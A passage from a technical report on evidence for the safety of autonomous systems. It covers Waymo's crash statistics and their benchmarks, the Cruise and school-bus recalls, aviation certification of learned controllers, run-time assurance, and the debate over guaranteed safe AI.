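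Injuries are much more frequent than deaths. American drivers had about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could show a lower rate with 3.9 million injury-free miles. This is why current comparisons focus on injuries and airbag deployments.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle was also 82 per cent lower than for human drivers, and the rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 per cent lower. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault.

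The last figure rests on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 85 to 99 per cent. For injuries of any severity, 183 crashes against an expected 1,024 give an interval of 79 to 85 per cent. These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

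The reduction varies with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types, explains that a type's share falls if its rate falls by more than the total rate. Waymo's intersection crashes have almost disappeared, so rear-end crashes make up a larger share of the total even if Waymo has no more of them than human drivers would.

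*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the newest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's comparison, covers 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections. The later figures use the same methods, but Waymo publishes them itself.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo calculates the benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction from 82 to 74 per cent.

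In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the result with a different method. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 159 would have been reported, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars. Those cars drove 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

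Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on only three crashes. Waymo's later figures are better evidence about cyclists because they cover more than five times the mileage.

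The two studies agree on injury crashes overall, for which Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81 per cent. But for San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use about 1.3. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense parts of the city, whereas the other averages over an urban area that extends to Oakland. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent in police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is strong, but no single percentage describes the reduction.

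Empty cars also lower the injury count. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, and 81 per cent of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those with occupied cars. Empty cars can't explain the whole result, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the Waymo car, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injuries.

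Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a further objection, that the study compares new cars with expensive sensors to old cars and distracted drivers, and so mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that such braking halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes. On those figures, it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 90 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The objection about distracted drivers is harder to answer, because nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive.

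According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

### Deaths and software updates

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths over that distance. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Waymo was not at fault, but crash statistics for human drivers also include cars that were not at fault.

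The figure of 1.09 is also a rate of deaths per mile driven, whereas Waymo counts how often one of its cars is involved in a crash. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six such involvements in Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence only if it had had at most one. It does not publish deaths as a separate category because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

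All these calculations assume that the driver never changes, but Waymo regularly replaces the software, and miles driven by an old release count as evidence for a new one only if the two behave alike. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet now adds nearly 4 million miles a week. A release that stays on the road for four weeks collects about 16 million miles. Even if it caused no serious injuries, the 3/n rule would only put its serious-injury rate below 0.19 per million miles, barely under the human benchmark of 0.21.

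Waymo therefore pools the data from all its software releases. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers also pool data on different manufacturers' braking systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of the service, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose the fleet drives 250 million miles with 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million, and then 20 million miles with a faulty release that is no better than human drivers. The pooled rate rises to only about 0.025, still 88 per cent below the human benchmark.

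### Simulation and the safety case

A company can test new software in simulation before using it on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. With this method, a company can test rare and deadly situations without first driving hundreds of millions of miles. But the reconstructions include only crashes that people have had, and software may fail in ways that people do not.

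Waymo decides whether to release software based on its safety case, an argument that the car is free of "unreasonable risk". To make this argument, the company divides the possible hazards into groups, sets a criterion for each group, and collects evidence that the car meets it. For example, evidence that the car does not hit pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans might come from simulations, tests on a closed track and records from the road.

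A safety case can combine proofs, such as one about following distance, with statistics and engineering judgement. Unlike a formal proof, it has no fixed rules of inference, so reviewers have to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The most serious danger is that it leaves out a hazard.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres.

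A distance rule could hardly have prevented the Cruise car's first impact with the pedestrian, because another driver's mistake had put her in front of the car. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Cruise would probably not have been to blame for that impact. The rule would have forbidden the car to move off again with a person in front of it, but only if the perception system had still been tracking her.

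The missing requirement was that, after a crash, the car must stay where it is until it has established that nobody is underneath or in contact with it. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, so the car has to distinguish the two cases, and it should stand still when in doubt. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change this behaviour. In its recall notice, it estimated that a similar accident with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of once every 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without such an accident.

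Cruise also failed to report the accident fully to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, and this led to a consent order in 2024. Crash statistics depend on companies to describe what happened and to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had not published enough mileage data.

### Driving past school buses

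American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings.

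In December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the fault to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, so the cars may have driven some 22 million miles in those eleven weeks. Because no collision occurred, the fault could not appear in crash statistics or federal crash reports.

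A distance rule doesn't prohibit passing a stopped school bus, because a car can do so with plenty of room. The car also needs a rule to stop when the bus signals and wait until the signals end, even if the road looks clear. The law requires this because a child may appear from behind the bus too late for any car to brake. Government Technology reports that the Austin school district described a Waymo passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

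Waymo had updated all the recalled cars by 17 November, but the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining a later incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 as well as the earlier ones. Testing whether an update works would require counting encounters with stopped buses instead of miles. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

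Two later recalls concern other special situations. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. Perception worked in this case, but the planner lacked the right response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed through freeway construction zones. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence about this risk.

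### What regulators require

The United States has no federal driving test for automated cars. Manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report crashes. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the damage threshold for reporting, bringing it closer to the one for police reports, which removes many trivial contacts from the data.

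The order was still in force in September 2026, but no national rule requires companies to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues ask for monthly mileage by location, split into driverless and supervised operation, and for one clear record per crash. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for testing and deployment.

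A United Nations regulation in force since 2021 requires automated lane-keeping systems on motorways not to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A broader proposed regulation on automated driving systems would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests and report on cars in service. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote on it in June 2026. A UN regulation normally takes at least six months after adoption to come into force, so this one could not bind manufacturers before about the start of 2027.

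Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in 2024, requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers crash 40 per cent less often than average, for example, the 68 per cent reduction that Teoh and colleagues found would shrink to 47 per cent when measured against careful drivers. Nobody knows the real figure because the mileage of careful drivers is not available.

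Engineers can instead model such a driver and compare the car with the model in simulation. The UN's lane-keeping regulation does this for a vehicle that cuts in ahead. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Waymo uses a similar model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Such a model gives a clear answer about a cut-in, but engineers need separate models for a flooded lane and a stopped school bus.

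## How the safety requirements compare

A car that has no rule for flooded lanes can still stop before it reaches the water. A drone that has no rule for its situation must still keep its rotors turning, and a walking robot must keep its balance. The times in the following table come from short calculations and one accident, so they are only order-of-magnitude figures.

| | Adaptive flight control | Helicopters and drones | Bipeds | Cars |
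|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must never happen | Loss of control, break-up in the air | Hitting the ground or an obstacle | A fall, a missed foothold, a collision | A collision that the car causes |
| Available fallback | Fixed gains or manual control | Climbing and hovering, or a safety pilot | Another step, or standing still under power | Braking to a stop |
| Time left to react | 17 s from limit cycle to break-up (X-15) | 0.55 s to fall from 1.5 m without thrust | 0.8 s for a 2 cm lean to reach 20 cm | 0.5 s response time, then 5 s of braking from 20 m/s |
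| Number of states | 12 for a rigid aircraft | 12 for a rigid quadrotor, 2 in the Berkeley proof | 10 for a planar robot with five links, 70 for a G1 | 3 for one car behind another, more for every other road user |
| Main unknown | Effect of the control surfaces | Airflow and wind | Ground contact and mass distribution | Other road users, and objects the sensors miss |
| Learning on hardware | Yes, in flight | Often, but racing policies learn in simulation | Small corrections only; humanoid policies learn in simulation | On race tracks; road cars learn from recorded data |
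| Who is harmed | The pilot | Usually only the aircraft; outdoors, also bystanders | The robot and people beside it | Passengers and other road users |
| Strongest guarantee shown | Stable tracking near the planned path, in a linearised model | No contact with floor or ceiling, in a two-state model with a correct disturbance bound | A stable gait, in a hybrid model with sufficiently strong motors | No collisions if everyone obeys the model's rules and the sensors are right |

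### Stopping, hovering and stepping

A stationary car with its brakes on stays where it is even if its computer fails. Standing still is therefore an invariant set that needs no controller, and a planner only has to prove that the car can stop. Where it stops also matters, because a car on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is still in danger, and the drivers behind it have to react in time.

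A hovering drone is safe only while its rotors turn and its battery lasts. None of the quadrotor proofs described so far includes the battery's charge among the states, so none rules out a fall when the battery runs out. A complete proof would have to show that the drone always keeps enough charge to land. Height gives an aircraft more time to recover. If we ignore air resistance, a drone that loses all thrust at 50 metres has 3.2 seconds before it hits the ground, but it hits at about 110 km/h. A helicopter can use those seconds to autorotate, which a quadrotor with fixed blade angles cannot do.

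A biped has less time. Suppose its centre of mass is l = 0.7 metres high, at rest, and x₀ = 2 cm ahead of the point where the ground supports it. In the linear inverted pendulum model, if the robot does nothing, this distance grows as

x(t) = x₀ cosh(t√(g/l))

where cosh, the hyperbolic cosine, soon grows almost exponentially. After 0.4 seconds, the duration of a step in the G1's gait, the distance is 4.7 cm. After 0.8 seconds it is 20 cm. A robot that reacts one step late has to recover from a lean more than four times as large, so it needs a fallback at every step. That fallback also uses the same legs and often the same network as the controller that has just failed.

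A designer needs more evidence of safety when the possible harm is greater. The small biped at MIT could fall repeatedly while it learned without doing much harm, but a road car endangers people who never agreed to take part in an experiment.

### Five requirements in all four settings

**Safety during learning.** The Berkeley quadrotor met this requirement in its first flight, even with an untrained controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum met it in simulation. An adaptive law with a Lyapunov proof keeps the error bounded while it adapts, but the bound may be larger than the constraint set allows. The Stanford helicopter relied on a pilot rather than a theorem for protection. Humanoid teams avoid the problem by training in simulation. The AMBER-3M team accepted barrier violations while their robot learned.

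A fallback also has to exist at every moment. Predictive filters and Althoff's planner guarantee this by keeping the last verified plan, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety prescribes a proper response for every dangerous situation. Walking is the weakest case because a biped's quadratic program may have no solution. MABEL's controller and the miniature race car's filter avoided this problem by relaxing a condition, which removed the guarantee.

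The third requirement is an error bound that the robot checks against data. The Berkeley quadrotor compared its disturbance bound with new measurements in flight, and this check kept it away from the fan. Neural Lander and Neural-Fly can also measure their prediction errors, but their theorems assume a limit on those errors. A car can measure how well its own brakes work, but it can't measure how hard the car in front can brake until that car brakes hard.

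Computation has to finish within the control period. MABEL's program needed a few hundred microseconds of each millisecond. The race car with the Gaussian process finished 99.8 per cent of its plans in time, but at 50 plans a second, one was still late about every ten seconds. With reachability analysis and neural certificates, most of the computation happens before the flight, but it must be repeated whenever the model changes. The computation took two seconds for the Berkeley quadrotor's two-state model and almost nine hours for the certificate of the quadrotor with lidar.

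**A known state estimate** is the requirement that researchers most often assume is met. The review by Brunke and colleagues assumes direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the robot's state and leaves out the problem of estimating it. The Berkeley quadrotor comes closest to meeting all five requirements, but cameras around the room supplied its position. Althoff and Dolan allow for bounded measurement errors, and Yang and colleagues include an estimator in their proof but assume an ideal lidar. Neither approach covers an outright misperception like the Cruise car's.

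### What aviation requires of learned components

Aviation authorities require that any catastrophic failure condition on a large passenger aircraft, such as one that would destroy it, have an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. No single failure may cause such a condition. By the 3/n rule, testing whether an aircraft meets the numerical target would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 820 years for a thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day.

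Engineers calculate an aircraft system's failure rate from the failure rates of its independent components. Software does not wear out, so aviation authorities instead require a development process that is stricter when a failure could do more harm. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers must trace the code back to written requirements.

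A trained network does not fit this process. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that a machine produces the network's detailed design, and that nobody can trace this design directly to what the function needs to do. SAE International and EUROCAE, the aircraft standards organisations that wrote it, had earlier concluded that existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, as Warwick reports in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

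According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue of their planned standard, ARP6983/ED-324, covers only models that learn from labelled examples before operation and do not change afterwards. It excludes software above level C, the level for failures that reduce safety margins or make the crew's work harder without threatening the aircraft. It also leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue.

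These limits exclude most of the controllers in the preceding cases. The MH-96 and Neural-Fly are excluded because they adapt in flight, and the controllers for racing drones and humanoids because they use reinforcement learning. Neural Lander's network was trained in a way the limits allow, but it probably still wouldn't qualify for use on a passenger aircraft, where an error close to the ground could be catastrophic.

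The first ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments, and the organisations missed their goal of publishing in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft in October 2026, with a target of 31 December. By June 2027, the group plans to complete an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules for AI. It distinguishes four levels, from Level 0, which gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions, to Level 3, which operates in real time with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which prepare for Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence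 in Aviation*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

EASA (2026) followed in June 2026 with draft guidance on reinforcement learning and Level 3, open for comment until 12 August. In the meantime, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are requirements for one design that the general rules do not cover.

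In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published an AI safety roadmap that distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The roadmap recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses. Both authorities are thus most cautious about controllers that change while they operate, which are the subject of this field.

EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people need a realistic role, training and a way to recover control. The X-15 accident supports this, since Adams could have disengaged the MH-96 but did not.

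### A simple controller that guards a complex one

Run-time assurance is the aviation term for a safety filter designed for certification, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one. Engineers concentrate their proofs on the aircraft monitor, the switch and the backup controller, which can be small enough to verify even if the learned controller is not. If these parts can prevent every catastrophic outcome, the authorities may accept a lower assurance level for the learned controller.

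Suppose a jet is diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, losing 100 metres of height per second. The backup takes one second to level the wings, then pulls up with a net acceleration of 4 g. The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses another 137 metres before it flies level. The monitor must therefore act at least 237 metres above the lowest permitted altitude. A pilot who needs two seconds longer would have to act at least 437 metres above it, so an automatic guard leaves the learned controller more room.

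The US Air Force tests learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16. *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, by Hatch and Kozaitis, describes the aircraft's flights with machine-learning agents in a programme of the defence research agency DARPA. Test pilots on board can disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

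Software limits supplement the pilots. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that a test programme in April 2026 evaluated improved safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. The same programme installed an agent from an outside supplier. This shows a practical advantage of run-time assurance over Waymo's crash statistics, because a proof about the software that enforces the limits remains valid when the agent changes.

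Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the X-62A made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in another campaign. Even if none of them involved a safety failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 11 per cent per intercept under the 3/n rule. Kohler describes the purpose of the safety rules but gives no evidence of how reliably they work.

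A guard might have helped the X-15 by switching from the MH-96 to fixed gains, which Adams did not do, but it would have needed measurements that the electrical fault had not corrupted. Humanoids lack an adequate backup, because no simple controller can yet recover a falling G1 in every situation where its learned policy might fail.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using arguments of this kind for advanced AI systems in general. It calls a system guaranteed safe if the system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that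 it does not.

They consider tests alone insufficient, because testers can miss failures and conditions can change afterwards. In their example, an automated car drives a million miles without intervention, and they conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. The chance of no failures in n miles at a failure rate of r per mile is e^(−rn), which gives only 63 per cent confidence in that conclusion. They add that the conclusion might no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around automated cars.

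Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers verified that software bugs would not cause a failure, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the risk of failure from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

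Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the initial state of a complex system accurately enough, or confirm that a physical machine matches the one in the proof. His strongest examples come from biology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to verify that a DNA sequence has a sufficiently low risk of harmful use, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered just 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also describes such biological models as far beyond the state of the art.

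Dalrymple and colleagues reply in advance that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a robot that issues 100 commands a second, n is 360,000 after an hour. To guarantee 99 per cent safety over that hour, ε must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody has measured a robot model's errors that precisely. The formula overstates the risk, because a wrong prediction does not always lead to an accident.

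They suggest that the model include a set of possible human actions, all of which the verifier must check. Althoff's planner already does this for other drivers. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

The Berkeley quadrotor is a small example of what Dalrymple and colleagues call a guaranteed safe system. Its world model was two equations with a disturbance bound, its specification was an altitude between 0 and 2.8 metres, and its verifier was the reachability calculation. The model was far from complete, but in the fan test the check on the disturbance bound caught the error in time. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same arrangement, with a monitor that checks for signs of an inaccurate model and a backup that brings the system to a safe state. They note that one cannot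 simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

This case weakens the objection that a model must be complete, because the theorem needs a correct bound on only one level set. But it covers only one room and one direction of motion. Dickson is right that drones and cars still do not come with proofs that they will never crash. Dalrymple and colleagues define a weaker guarantee, which holds relative to a model. Dickson also expects proofs about approximate models to make cars and drones safer.

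Many of the other cases don't meet even that weaker guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and require at least level 8 for strong guarantees. Humanoid teams evaluate their policies in simulation by testing them under randomised conditions, which is level 3. A sound proof relative to a model, such as the neural certificates for pendulums and quadrotors, is level 9.

Incomplete specifications are a more serious problem than incomplete models, because a robot can detect a wrong model by comparing its predictions with its measurements but can't detect a missing rule that way. Cruise's car, for example, lacked a rule to stay put after a crash. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, with a smaller set of core safety rules for unexpected situations. Any such core would include "avoid collisions", but a Waymo could follow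 that rule and still pass a stopped school bus.
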